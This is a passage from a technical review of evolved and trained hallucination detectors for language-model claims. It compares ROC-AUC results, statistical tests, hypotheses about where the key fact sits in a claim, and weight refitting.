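Seleznyov and colleagues reported the Claude detectors that ranked 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 30th out of 30 by average test score, and every second one of the 16 gpt-oss-120B detectors. The last column gives the numbers of datasets on which each detector was significantly better than Sequence Probability, not significantly different, or significantly worse.

| Detector | Average ROC-AUC | Difference from Sequence Probability | Wins / ties / losses |
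|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Probability | 68.7 | | |
| Evo-Anth-1 | 73.4 | +4.6 | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| Evo-Anth-8 | 72.7 | +4.0 | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| Evo-Anth-15 | 71.9 | +3.2 | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| Evo-Anth-22 | 71.6 | +2.9 | 5 / 3 / 1 |
| Evo-Anth-30 | 71.0 | +2.3 | 5 / 2 / 2 |
| Evo-Gpt-1 | 70.8 | +2.1 | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| Evo-Gpt-3 | 70.6 | +1.9 | 5 / 2 / 2 |
| Evo-Gpt-5 | 70.6 | +1.9 | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| Evo-Gpt-7 | 68.7 | 0.0 | 5 / 4 / 0 |
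| Evo-Gpt-9 | 68.7 | 0.0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Evo-Gpt-11 | 64.5 | −4.2 | – |
| Evo-Gpt-13 | 63.8 | −4.9 | – |
| Evo-Gpt-15 | 62.0 | −6.7 | – |

Three of the eight gpt-oss-120B detectors beat the baseline, two equal it, and three fall well below it. All 16 detectors were among the top scorers on the PopQA validation split, so a good score there does not guarantee that a detector will work on other datasets. If Evo-Gpt-15 matched Sequence Probability's score of 74.1 on the PopQA test split, its average on the eight unseen datasets would be 60.5, compared with 68.0 for Sequence Probability. If it scored higher on PopQA, its average on the unseen datasets would be even lower.

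These nine-dataset averages also include PopQA, the dataset used in the search, where we would expect the largest gain. Evo-Anth-1 scored 83 on the PopQA test split, about nine points above the baseline. We calculate that without PopQA, its average gain drops from 4.6 to about 4.1 points. Evo-Anth-15 scored 81 on PopQA, and without it, its average gain drops from 3.2 to about 2.7 points. Most of the average improvement therefore comes from datasets the search never used.

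Sequence Probability was the strongest of the study's five baselines, but the benchmark includes a better method that also needs no training. Vazhentsev and colleagues showed Llama ten examples and asked it to explain briefly whether each claim was true or false, then give a verdict. This method averaged 74.7, compared with 71.6 for Sequence Probability. However, it took about 250 milliseconds per claim, compared with about 30 for Sequence Probability, and Llama often refused to judge claims in languages other than English. Seleznyov and colleagues did not include this method, so it is unclear whether their best detector is more accurate than asking the scored model for a verdict, though an evolved program would probably be faster.

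### What counts as a win

Seleznyov and colleagues counted wins and losses with a paired bootstrap test. For each dataset, the test draws a random sample of claims with replacement, so some claims appear several times and others not at all. It computes both detectors' ROC-AUC on this sample and records the difference, then repeats the process many times. If the difference almost always favours the same detector, the result counts as a win or a loss. The test is paired because both detectors score the same sample, so an unusually easy sample raises both scores and has less effect on the difference.

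The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows. They compared 14 detectors with Sequence Probability on nine datasets, for 126 comparisons. If they corrected for all of them, a 5 percent threshold would become 0.04 percent. Six wins are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling of claims.

Evo-Gpt-7 has five wins and no losses, but its average gain rounds to zero, so the wins may be too small to matter. It probably makes a tiny change to Sequence Probability that helps slightly but consistently.

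A tie on a small dataset may also hide a useful difference. We estimate a standard error of about 3 points for a ROC-AUC of 68 on AVeriTeC, compared with less than half a point for a similar score on Wild Hallucinations. The error in a paired difference is usually smaller, but a gain would still have to be much larger on AVeriTeC than on Wild Hallucinations to count as a win.

The study does not list which datasets were wins, but PopQA is almost certainly one of Evo-Anth-1's six, because Evo-Anth-1 scored 83 on it, far above Sequence Probability's 95 percent confidence interval of 72.7 to 75.4. If so, Evo-Anth-1 had five wins, one tie and two losses on the eight unseen datasets. This is good evidence of transfer, but the two losses were significant, so a user can't safely replace Sequence Probability with Evo-Anth-1 everywhere.

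### The 6.7 percent figure

The study's abstract reports an improvement of up to 6.7 percent, which is Evo-Anth-1's relative gain (4.6 points divided by the baseline's 68.7). Seleznyov and colleagues ranked the 30 Claude detectors by their test scores, so Evo-Anth-1 is by definition the best of them on these nine datasets. Someone with only the PopQA validation scores would not have known which detector to pick.

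The median detector, Evo-Anth-15, is a better guide to what such a person could expect. It gained 3.2 points (4.7 percent), and Seleznyov and colleagues describe it as representative of a method with good validation results and unknown test performance. Evo-Anth-30, the lowest-ranked of the thirty, still gained 2.3 points (3.3 percent). The search therefore produced an improvement even without picking the winner after the test, but the headline figure is larger because the winner was picked that way.

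Most of the 2.4-point gap between the first and last of the thirty detectors is probably a real difference on these kinds of claims, with luck in which claims each dataset contains explaining only part of it. We estimate that an average over the nine datasets has a standard error of about half a point, and much of that error is shared by all the detectors, so it doesn't affect the gap. The order of the thirty could still change on a different kind of dataset.

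Seleznyov and colleagues could show how well a more carefully chosen detector would perform by reporting the test score of the detector that ranked first on PopQA validation. They must already have this score. They could also choose a detector using four of the unseen datasets and test it on the other four.

### Results by dataset

Seleznyov and colleagues published scores by dataset for Evo-Anth-1 and Evo-Anth-15 but not for the Sequence Probability baseline, so the table takes the baseline scores from Vazhentsev and colleagues. The differences are approximate because the evolved detectors' scores are rounded to whole points.

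| Dataset | Evo-Anth-1 | Evo-Anth-15 | Sequence Probability, Vazhentsev and colleagues | Evo-Anth-1 minus Sequence Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 83 | 81 | 78.2 | +4.8 |
| Companies | 89 | 84 | 74.9 | +14.1 |
| CounterFact | 78 | 76 | 70.1 | +7.9 |
| Common Claims | 69 | 67 | 65.0 | +4.0 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 95.8 | +3.2 |
| AVeriTeC | 68 | 68 | 67.4 | +0.6 |
| X-Fact | 53 | 51 | 53.5 | −0.5 |
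| UHead | 68 | 67 | 69.9 | −1.9 |
| Wild Hallucinations | 65 | 66 | 70.0 | −5.0 |

Performance improves by an average of 8.4 points on the three template datasets (Companies, CounterFact and Cities). Companies alone accounts for about half of the total gain over the nine datasets. Performance also improves on Common Claims, but it falls by an average of 1.7 points on the four datasets of real statements and long-form claims. Evo-Anth-15 follows the same pattern, with its largest gains on Companies and CounterFact and its largest loss on Wild Hallucinations.

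Only this broad pattern is reliable, because Sequence Probability scores about three points lower on average in the central study than in the benchmark paper, and about four points lower on PopQA. If the gap is about three points on every dataset, Evo-Anth-1 would gain three or four points on AVeriTeC and lose about two on Wild Hallucinations. The template datasets would still show the largest gains.

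The two teams may have used different versions of the data. For their similarity analysis, Seleznyov and colleagues drew about 1,800 claims from each of the training subsets of X-Fact and UHead. Filtering cut the benchmark's X-Fact claims from 2,315 to 1,131 and its UHead claims from 2,057 to 921, so their study may have used claims that the filter removed. The prompts may also have differed. Vazhentsev and colleagues placed each claim after the request "Generate true statement" when they extracted hidden states, and such a request would also change the token probabilities.

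The central study's table and chart also disagree. Evo-Anth-1's nine scores in the table average 74.7, but the chart of averages gives 73.4. For Evo-Anth-15, the figures are 73.2 and 71.9. Both gaps are about 1.3 points, and rounding could explain at most half a point of each, which suggests that the researchers computed the chart and the table on somewhat different data. Publishing Sequence Probability's score on each dataset, from the same run as the evolved detectors, would settle most of these questions.

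### Why the template datasets are weaker evidence

Vazhentsev and colleagues call the rule-generated datasets, which researchers have used many times, "largely saturated". They suspect that some methods were designed to fit these datasets and that models may have been trained on them. They point to Mass Mean Probe, a trained detector that Marks and Tegmark introduced alongside Cities. The probe scored 99.9 on Cities but only 57.4 on UHead and 56.3 on Wild Hallucinations.

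This criticism applies less directly to the evolved detectors, because the search never used these datasets to compute fitness. But a search model such as Claude may have learned from papers which methods work well on them. Even without contamination, few of the claims that people need to check resemble short sentences with one altered word.

A ceiling alone doesn't explain the lack of improvement on the harder datasets. When Vazhentsev and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1, a much larger model, to judge the claims, it scored 87.0 on UHead and 81.8 on Wild Hallucinations. GPT-4.1 has more factual knowledge than Llama, so its scores don't prove that Llama's internal numbers contain the missing information. But Llama's own judgments scored 72.8 and 73.8, about three to four points above Sequence Probability on both datasets. Llama therefore has some useful knowledge that Sequence Probability and,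 apparently, the evolved programs can't extract.

X-Fact is different because nearly every method does badly on it. GPT-4.1 scored only 62.8, and Llama's verdicts scored 51.9. Many of X-Fact's claims concern local politics at a particular time, which a model may never have learned about. Gupta and Srikumar also found that patterns in wording do not carry over well between sources. They trained a classifier on the text of the claims alone. Its F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and runs here from 0 to 100, was 38.2 on new claims from websites in its training data, but 16.2 on claims from other websites and 14.7 on claims in other languages.

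### Does the key fact come last?

Our own hypothesis is that the evolved detectors do well on template datasets partly because their claims, like PopQA claims, end with the fact to check, as in "The city of Baghdad is in China" and "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish". Real statements vary more in structure. In "Muslim prayers are compulsory in Catholic schools", the doubtful word is probably "compulsory", in the middle.

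An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the words outside the key fact add an amount of surprise that varies between claims with a standard deviation of 4 and has nothing to do with truth. The key fact adds 3 more points of surprise on average when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, then:

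ROC-AUC = 100 × Φ( d / (s√2) )

Here d is the difference between the average scores of false and true claims, s is the standard deviation of scores within each group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. We compare Sequence Probability, which gives every word full weight, with a detector that gives the last part of a claim full weight and the rest a quarter of that.

| Detector and type of claim | d | s | ROC-AUC |
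|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Probability, either type | 3 | √(4² + 2²) = 4.47 | 68 |
| Position weighting, key fact last | 3 | √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 | 83 |
| Position weighting, key fact early | 0.75 | √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.03 | 55 |

The same weighting raises the score by 15 points when the fact comes last and lowers it by 13 when the fact comes early. On a dataset that mixes both cases, the score could stay almost the same.

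The results also suggest that transfer depends more on a claim's sentence structure than on who or what wrote it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the answers for PopQA and wrote the texts for Wild Hallucinations, yet Evo-Anth-1 does worst relative to the baseline on Wild Hallucinations. It gains most on Companies and CounterFact, which Llama did not write. However, these results don't isolate the effect of sentence structure, because PopQA and Wild Hallucinations also differ in how their labels were made.

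One weakness of the hypothesis is that we don't know how much Evo-Anth-1 relies on position, because its 36 features are unpublished. Evo-Gpt-1 and Evo-Gpt-3 do use position, but Seleznyov and colleagues report only their averages and win-loss counts. Evo-Gpt-1 and Evo-Anth-1 both have six wins, one tie and two losses, though not necessarily on the same datasets.

Another possible explanation is that Llama has learned more about large companies and cities than about the subjects of other claims, so any method that extracts this knowledge better than Sequence Probability does will gain most there. Llama's own verdicts, which use no position weighting, support this explanation. They beat Sequence Probability by 14.6 points on Companies, almost exactly Evo-Anth-1's margin, and by 5.3 points on CounterFact. But the verdicts also did better than Sequence Probability on UHead and Wild Hallucinations,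 where Evo-Anth-1 seems to do worse. That difference is hard to explain by better access to Llama's knowledge, but position weighting could explain it. Both explanations may be partly right.

### How to test the hypothesis

The simplest test is to add a few words after the key fact. "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland" could become "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland, and this sentence ends here." The model computes each token's probability from earlier tokens only, so the probabilities up to "Switzerland" stay the same. The ending would change every claim's Sequence Probability score by a similar amount, so that method's ROC-AUC should barely change. A detector that favours late tokens would give most of its weight to the uninformative ending, so its advantage should shrink or disappear.

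A drop might also occur because the longer sentence affects some other feature of the program. As a control, researchers could put similar words at the beginning: "This sentence starts here, and the city of Zürich is in Switzerland." Both versions are about equally long, but only the control ends with the key fact. If an evolved detector does well on the control and badly on the version with the added ending, position is the likely reason.

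Reversing the sentence would be a poorer test because the surprising word would still come fairly late. In "Switzerland is the country where Zürich is located", the model can't detect a mismatch until it reaches "Zürich".

A second test could use the existing Wild Hallucinations claims. Annotators or a language model would mark the key fact in each claim. Researchers would then group the claims by where that fact appears and compare the evolved detector with Sequence Probability in each group. If our hypothesis is right, the evolved detector should do better than Sequence Probability when the fact is at the end and worse when it is elsewhere. If it does worse by the same amount in both cases, the obscure subjects or the labels are a more likely cause. With more than 36,000 claims, even fairly small differences should be detectable.

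The annotators should mark where the key fact begins as well as where it ends, because Snel and Oh found that the signal is concentrated in the first token of a false passage. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar effect. Across 1,136 false passages, average entropy rose from 1.18 just before the passage to 1.66 at its start.

In the same work, false passages had 0.295 more entropy than true ones when different models wrote the two, but only 0.090 more when the same model wrote both. This suggests that writing style explained much of the larger difference, which is a reason to have one writer produce both the true and the false versions of any new test claims.

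### Negated claims

The nine datasets leave out some simple changes that could defeat these detectors. For example, they don't include Marks and Tegmark's version of Cities with "not" in every sentence. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model they tested, LLaMA-2-70B, gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between a sentence's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for the original Cities sentences and −0.63 for the negated ones. For sentences about the meanings of Spanish words, negation lowered it from 0.95 to −0.89.

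Sequence Probability would therefore tend to rank negated city claims backwards, with a ROC-AUC below 50. A detector that gives extra weight to a surprising ending could do even worse, because the misleading probability appears there. Common Claims contains some negated sentences, such as the one about tomatoes, but it doesn't pair them with positive versions, so its overall score can't isolate the effect of negation. Marks and Tegmark have published the negated Cities sentences, and scoring them would take only one pass through Llama per claim.

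## Is evolving a detector better than training one on the same labels?

The best trained detector is more accurate than the best evolved one, both on PopQA and on average over the eight unseen datasets. But seven of nine detectors trained on PopQA do worse than plain Sequence Probability on the unseen datasets, while all the shortlisted Claude programs beat it on average. Seleznyov and colleagues did not include trained detectors, so this comparison combines their results with those of Vazhentsev and colleagues.

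### What "unsupervised" means here

In this field, a detector usually counts as unsupervised if it was not fitted to labelled examples. Sequence Probability qualifies because its formula does not depend on PopQA's labels. But fitness scores computed from those labels guided the search that produced Evo-Anth-1, so the labels shaped both its features and their weights.

The central study uses "unsupervised" to describe only the finished program, which needs no labels. A trained classifier needs no labels after training either, so a short Python function containing its fitted weights would be just as "unsupervised" in this sense as Evo-Anth-1.

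The search gets less out of each label than training does, because the search model receives overall scores instead of results for individual claims. The hand-made formulas in the central study used no labels, so beating them does not show that evolution uses labels well. A fairer test is to compare evolved detectors with detectors trained on the same split.

### Refitting the evolved weights

Seleznyov and colleagues made one comparison of this kind. They kept the features of Evo-Anth-1 and Evo-Anth-15 but replaced the evolved weights with weights from logistic regression on the PopQA training split. For a program with n features, logistic regression uses this formula:

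probability that the claim is false = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ)))

It sets b and the weights to the values that make the training labels most probable. The outer function changes the scores but not their order, so for ROC-AUC the result is still a weighted sum of features, like the evolved program.

The table shows how many points each program gained or lost when its weights changed. The averages in the last row are ours.

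| Dataset | Evo-Anth-1, refitted | Evo-Anth-15, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, training split | +2 | +3 |
| PopQA, test split | +1 | +2 |
| AVeriTeC | −4 | −3 |
| X-Fact | +4 | 0 |
| UHead | +1 | +2 |
| Cities | −1 | −1 |
| Companies | −2 | +6 |
| Common Claims | −3 | +1 |
| CounterFact | −1 | +3 |
| Wild Hallucinations | 0 | −2 |
| Average of the eight unseen datasets | −0.75 | +0.75 |

Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that the evolved weights generalize slightly better to unseen datasets. That holds for Evo-Anth-1, but for Evo-Anth-15 the evolved weights generalize worse by an equal margin.

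The comparison for Evo-Anth-1 is also biased towards the evolved weights, because the program ranked first on these datasets with those weights. Evo-Anth-15, the median program, gives a fairer comparison. Its average improvement comes entirely from the Companies dataset, and the average change over the other seven unseen datasets is zero. Overall, the two ways of setting weights seem to transfer about equally well.

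Refitting also removes the difference between the two programs. Evo-Anth-1 leads Evo-Anth-15 by about 1.4 points on the unseen datasets with evolved weights, but both average about 73 after refitting. The lead therefore came from the weights, and the median program's features seem to be as good as the winner's.

This experiment tests only the weights, because the search had already used the PopQA labels to find the features. It suggests that the search model could be used mainly to find features, with the weights set by a regression, which takes seconds to fit.

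### Why different weights can rank claims alike

The evolved and refitted weights are only weakly correlated, at −0.23 for Evo-Anth-1 and 0.06 for Evo-Anth-15. Seleznyov and colleagues take this as a sign that evolution finds a different kind of solution from training, but very different weights can produce nearly the same scores when the features overlap.

Suppose a program has four features, all on the same scale, and every pair has a correlation of 0.7. One version gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation between the two lists of weights is −1, the lowest possible. For these weights, the correlation between the two versions' scores is:

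(0.7 + 0.3 × Σaᵢbᵢ) / (0.7 + 0.3 × Σaᵢ²) = (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.20) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 0.96

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two versions' weights for feature i. The scores are almost the same because the features mostly measure the same thing, so it hardly matters which one gets the most weight.

Statisticians call this the flat maximum effect. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) gives a short proof for weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The correlation between any such weighted sum of the features and their plain average is at least as high as the lowest row average in the table of correlations between the features. In the example, each row contains a 1 and three values of 0.7, so the correlation can't fall below 0.775. With 36 features and the same correlations, the lower limit would be 0.71.

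The proof may not apply strictly to these detectors, because a regression on overlapping features often produces negative weights. The refitted programs must also rank some claims differently from the evolved ones. Refitting Evo-Anth-15 raised its score on Companies by six points, and we estimate a standard error of about one point for a single score on that dataset. The flat maximum effect can explain why the averages are close, but some differences on individual datasets are probably real.

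A correlation between weights is a weak measure. It depends on the units of the features, since a feature expressed as a fraction needs a weight 100 times as large as the same feature as a percentage. Seleznyov and colleagues do not say whether they put the features on a common scale first. With only 36 pairs of weights, two unrelated lists would typically have a correlation about 0.17 above or below zero, so −0.23 is not clear evidence of a relationship.

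### How INTRA uses hidden states

The strongest trained detector in the benchmark is INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), which Vazhentsev and colleagues developed themselves. It uses the scored model's hidden states, where the evolutionary search found almost nothing useful. INTRA runs the claim through Llama once, then computes its score in three steps.

The first step combines the hidden states of all the tokens in a layer into one list of numbers. Each token's weight depends on its hidden state h and a learned list of numbers θ:

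weight of token i = exp(θ·hᵢ) / Σ exp(θ·hₖ)

The dot in θ·h means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The sum in the formula covers every token in the claim. Suppose θ·h is 0 for "Oslo", "is" and "in" but 2 for "Sweden". The exponentials are 1, 1, 1 and 7.4, so "Sweden" gets 71 percent of the weight and the other words get about 10 percent each. Because the weight depends on the hidden state, an important token can get a high weight anywhere in the claim.

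In the second step, a linear classifier turns this combined list into a probability that the claim is true. INTRA does this separately for each layer from 11 to 22, roughly the middle third of Llama's layers, so it has twelve probabilities for each claim.

The third step combines the twelve probabilities. One layer's probabilities might all lie between 0.45 and 0.55 while another's run from 0.01 to 0.99, so INTRA first puts them on a common scale by adjusting each layer's values to follow the same distribution. A regression with a penalty on large weights then adds them up:

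INTRA = b + Σ βₗ q(pₗ)

Here pₗ is the probability from layer l, q is the rescaling, and βₗ is the layer's weight. A high value means the claim is probably true, so reversing the sign gives a hallucination score. The researchers fitted the first two steps on one part of the PopQA training data and the third step on the rest. This keeps the regression from giving a layer a large weight just because its classifier has memorized its training claims.

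Combining layers 11 to 22 raised the average over all nine datasets to 77.7, from 74.4 for layer 16 alone. The first layers alone averaged 65.3 and the last layers alone 68.0.

The benchmark also includes simpler methods related to INTRA. SAPLMA trains one linear classifier on the hidden states of layer 16. Sheeps combines tokens with learned weights, as INTRA does, and trains small classifiers on the result.

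### Trained and evolved detectors on the same datasets

We computed the averages over the eight unseen datasets from the two papers' results. The gain column compares each detector with the Sequence Probability result from the same paper. For the evolved programs, we estimated the gain by removing PopQA from the published nine-dataset average. The times are for Ministral 8B, which is about the same size as Llama-3.1-8B, on one A100 processor.

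| Detector | Used PopQA labels | PopQA test split | Average of eight unseen datasets | Gain over Sequence Probability on unseen datasets | Milliseconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | Yes | 89 | 76 | +5.4 | 56 |
| Prompted verdicts | No | 73 | 75 | +4.1 | 250 |
| Evo-Anth-1 | Yes | 83 | 74 | +4.1 | – |
| Sheeps | Yes | 89 | 73 | +2.5 | 67 |
| Evo-Anth-15 | Yes | 81 | 72 | +2.7 | – |
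| Sequence Probability, Vazhentsev and colleagues | No | 78 | 71 | – | 30 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 89 | 68 | −3.0 | 31 |

INTRA leads Evo-Anth-1 in both raw scores and gains over Sequence Probability, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On the unseen datasets, INTRA's average score is 2.6 points higher. Its average gain is only 1.3 points higher, because Sequence Probability scored lower in the central study than in INTRA's. On PopQA, INTRA's lead is about six points in raw score and about two in gain. Rounding matters less, because although the evolved detectors' scores are published as whole numbers, the errors should mostly cancel in an average of eight.

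Choosing Evo-Anth-1 by its test rank, however, favors the evolved detectors. Against the more representative Evo-Anth-15, INTRA leads by about four points in raw scores and by 2.7 in gains. Vazhentsev and colleagues could also have tuned INTRA to their own benchmark, but they don't seem to have chosen its layers that way, since layers 13 to 19 would have given a slightly higher average.

INTRA's largest leads over Evo-Anth-1 are 8.5 points on Wild Hallucinations and 6 on Common Claims. On Wild Hallucinations, INTRA also beats Sequence Probability by 3.5 points, while Evo-Anth-1 seems to fall below it. INTRA may do better because it can give weight to the key fact wherever it appears. But on UHead, whose claims also come from long texts, INTRA scores 3.5 points below Sequence Probability.

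Training on PopQA often produces detectors that work well only on PopQA. SAPLMA is nearly as good as INTRA on PopQA, but its score drops by about 21 points on the unseen datasets, compared with 13 for INTRA and 9 for Evo-Anth-1. Of the nine detectors that Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on PopQA, only INTRA and Sheeps beat Sequence Probability on average across the unseen datasets. The shortlisted Claude programs beat Sequence Probability more consistently, perhaps partly because most searches started from it, but several gpt-oss-120B programs scored well below it.

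The comparison also mixes two differences, because INTRA is trained and uses hidden states, while the Claude programs are evolved and use token statistics. Hidden states may account for much of INTRA's lead. TAD, another trained detector, uses attention weights and token confidence instead, and scored 84 on PopQA but only 63 on the unseen datasets. A more direct comparison for Evo-Anth-1 would be a logistic regression on ordinary token statistics chosen by a person, such as the average, maximum and final surprise, but neither paper includes one.

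### Asking the model for a verdict

Prompted verdicts, in which Llama judges whether each claim is true or false, use no PopQA labels. Even so, their average across nine datasets is 74.7, almost equal to that of Sheeps. They work best for the most obscure subjects in PopQA, where Sequence Probability fails. But when the claim was not in English, Llama refused or gave a similar non-answer in up to 58 percent of cases.

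The prompt contains no request for a degree of confidence. If the score is just the verdict, ROC-AUC is the average of the percentage of false claims that Llama rejects and the percentage of true claims that it accepts. For example, rejecting 70 percent of false claims and accepting 80 percent of true ones would give 75. A user could not make such a detector stricter or more lenient by moving a cut-off, because there are only two scores.

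Verdicts are slow because Llama writes several tokens, while the other methods in the table need only one pass. Seleznyov and colleagues did not time their programs. A program that uses only log-probabilities should take about 30 milliseconds, the same as Sequence Probability. One that also uses entropy could take longer than INTRA, because mean token entropy took 84 milliseconds in the benchmark.

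An evolved program therefore makes the most sense when token probabilities are available but hidden states are not, or when people need to inspect the formula. If hidden states and PopQA labels are available, the current results favor INTRA.

### Does evolution prevent overfitting?

Seleznyov and colleagues describe the search model's prior knowledge and the selection of whole programs, their suggested reasons for the lack of overfitting, as an implicit regularizer. A regularizer is anything that keeps a model from following the noise in its training data. Ridge regression, a common example, adds a penalty for large weights:

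training error + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

A larger λ pulls the weights more strongly toward zero. If a language model can already estimate the right weights well, its estimates could be a better target than zero. The penalty on each weight would then be λ(wⱼ − μⱼ)², where μⱼ is the model's estimate.

In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) tested this idea on five datasets, on topics such as house prices and heart disease. They asked language models to guess 50 sets of weights per dataset and used the averages as targets. They trained on one population and tested on another, for example training on newer housing and testing on older housing. The guesses helped on four of the five datasets and reduced squared error by up to 7.9 percent. Control experiments that assigned the guesses to the wrong features or reversed some of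 their signs indicated that the benefit came from knowledge about particular features.

This only partly supports the conjecture. On three of the four datasets, the guesses helped at least as much on new data from the training population, so they improved the fit generally rather than transfer specifically. On heart disease, they made the predicted probabilities more accurate but barely changed the ranking of patients, which ROC-AUC measures. They had no useful effect on the largest dataset, which has about 27,000 training rows. Langseth and colleagues also included hints about the expected signs of important weights in their prompts, so some of the knowledge in the guesses came from the researchers.

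*What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. The researchers measured whether a model predicted "positive" or "negative" after phrases such as "The impact of age on cancer recurrence is". They turned these predictions into targets for the weights and trained on deliberately unrepresentative parts of 15 datasets. On average, the targets recovered 42 percent of the performance lost to the unrepresentative data.

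Both studies used variables whose effects many texts describe, but a language model has probably learned much less about how the largest jump in surprise between neighbouring tokens relates to truth. In the central study, adding domain knowledge to the prompt did not help gpt-oss-120B, though nobody tried this with a Claude model.

The other half of the conjecture concerns selection. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write up to five programs and kept the one with the fewest errors on separate validation data. They proved a bound on the chosen program's error that requires the model to be likely enough to write a good program. If one proposal in 100 is good, about 370 proposals will include a good one with 97.5 percent probability. Choosing among k programs then adds a small error, of the same form as the Hoeffding bound on lucky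 scores, so this kind of selection causes little overfitting. The detector search has less protection because it reuses its training claims.

In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, prior knowledge helped most when the data followed an exact rule. From 200 examples, their method with GPT-5 found programs that were 100 percent accurate on 10 of 13 tasks, including testing whether a 100-digit number is prime. On five ordinary datasets, it was best on one and within two points of the best standard classifier on the others. Hallucination detection seems closer to the ordinary datasets, because no known exact rule separates true claims from false ones.

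The logistic regressions are the best evidence that no special explanation is needed for how well the evolved weights generalize. Their weights were fitted without a language model's guesses or selection among programs, yet they scored only about two points lower on the PopQA test split than on the training split, compared with one point for the evolved weights. They also transferred about as well as the evolved weights. The training split may simply be large enough to fit 36 weights without much overfitting. The number of weights is also a poor guide to transfer. By our count, INTRA has roughly 98,000 fitted numbers in its layer classifiers and token weights, and it has the best unseen average of the trained and evolved detectors.

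Rough weights can also help when the data change. According to *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026), equal weights can beat fitted ones when the differences in importance between variables are smaller than the errors in estimating them. Hand gives an example from bank loans, where a decision tree at first predicted defaults better than a simple linear model. Its advantage faded as the customers changed, because the finer patterns it had learned did not last. Evolved weights could likewise transfer well because they are not finely tuned to PopQA.

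### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could keep the features of each shortlisted Claude program and compare several ways of setting the weights on the unseen datasets:

| How to set the weights | What it would mean if they transfer as well as the evolved weights |
|---|---|
| Equal sizes, with signs from the training labels | Exact weights hardly matter |
| Claude's guess from a description of the features, without any scores | Prior knowledge is enough |
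| Random changes, kept when the PopQA score improves | Selection is enough |
| Ridge regression | Ordinary training is enough |
| The evolved weights, shuffled among the features | The match between weights and features does not matter |

The shuffled weights follow the controls of Langseth and colleagues. If all five versions did about equally well, the flat maximum effect would be the best explanation. If Claude's guesses did well and the shuffled weights did badly, prior knowledge would be a more likely explanation.

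The researchers should repeat the comparison with 100, 300 and 1,000 labelled claims, because a regularizer matters most when data are scarce. This would require new searches, since the existing evolved weights came from the full training split. At the reported price for Sonnet 4.5, one search at each of the three sizes would cost at most about $150.

Prior knowledge could also help Claude choose features, which none of these versions would test. To test this, researchers could fit the same kind of regression to two other feature sets, one that Claude writes without seeing any scores and one that software generates at random from the same token probabilities. If both sets reached the same score on PopQA but Claude's did better on the unseen datasets, its prior knowledge would be helping it choose features that transfer.

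## Do evolved detectors carry over to other tasks and other scored models?

Outside claim checking, the evolved detectors mostly match Sequence Probability or do worse. Seleznyov and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questions, solve math problems, translate and summarize, then used the detectors to pick out its weakest outputs. Llama was the only model scored, so we don't know how well the detectors work with others.

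### Withholding the least certain answers

In selective prediction, a system withholds the outputs that a detector scores as most uncertain. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) suggests handling those queries another way, for example by hand.

ROC-AUC suits this task poorly because it needs every output to be either right or wrong, while a translation can be partly good. The study therefore uses the Prediction-Rejection Ratio (PRR). Software rejects the outputs one by one, most uncertain first, and tracks the average quality of the rest, which gives a rejection curve. Rejecting at random leaves the average unchanged on the whole, while a perfect ranking removes the worst outputs first. *Why Don't You Know?* gives the formula:

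PRR = (detector's area − random area) / (perfect area − random area)

Each area lies under the corresponding rejection curve. A PRR of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. Seleznyov and colleagues use only the first half of the curve, because few users would want a system that withholds more than half its answers.

If four translations have quality scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, a detector might correctly reject the one scoring 30 first, but then reject the 70 instead of the 50.

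| Share rejected | Random | Perfect ranking | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 | 70 |

With straight lines joining these points, the perfect curve averages 10 points above the random curve, and the detector's curve averages 7.5 points above it. The PRR is therefore 7.5 / 10 = 0.75.

### Results on eight datasets

The datasets come from *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a toolkit and benchmark for uncertainty methods. The study gives average output lengths for three of the datasets. For comparison, the atomic claims average 10 to 25 tokens.

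| Dataset | Task | Quality measure | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBI | Questions about very short stories | Exact match | – |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a text | F1 | – |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | Exact match | – |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | ROUGE-L | 51 tokens |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Exact match | 140 tokens |
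| WMT14 and WMT19 | Translation, two language pairs each | BLEU | – |
| SAMSum | Summaries of chat conversations | ROUGE-L | 68 tokens |

Exact match accepts only the reference answer. F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU give partial credit for words or phrases that an output shares with a reference text.

The next table shows some of the results. The translation column is our average over the four language pairs.

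| Detector | Average | BaBI | CoQA | GSM8K | Translation | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP×ExpectedRank | 54.6 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 90.2 | 37.3 | 32.8 |
| SP×MeanEntropy | 54.6 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 37.7 | 32.9 |
| RAUQ | 54.6 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 88.5 | 38.2 | 32.4 |
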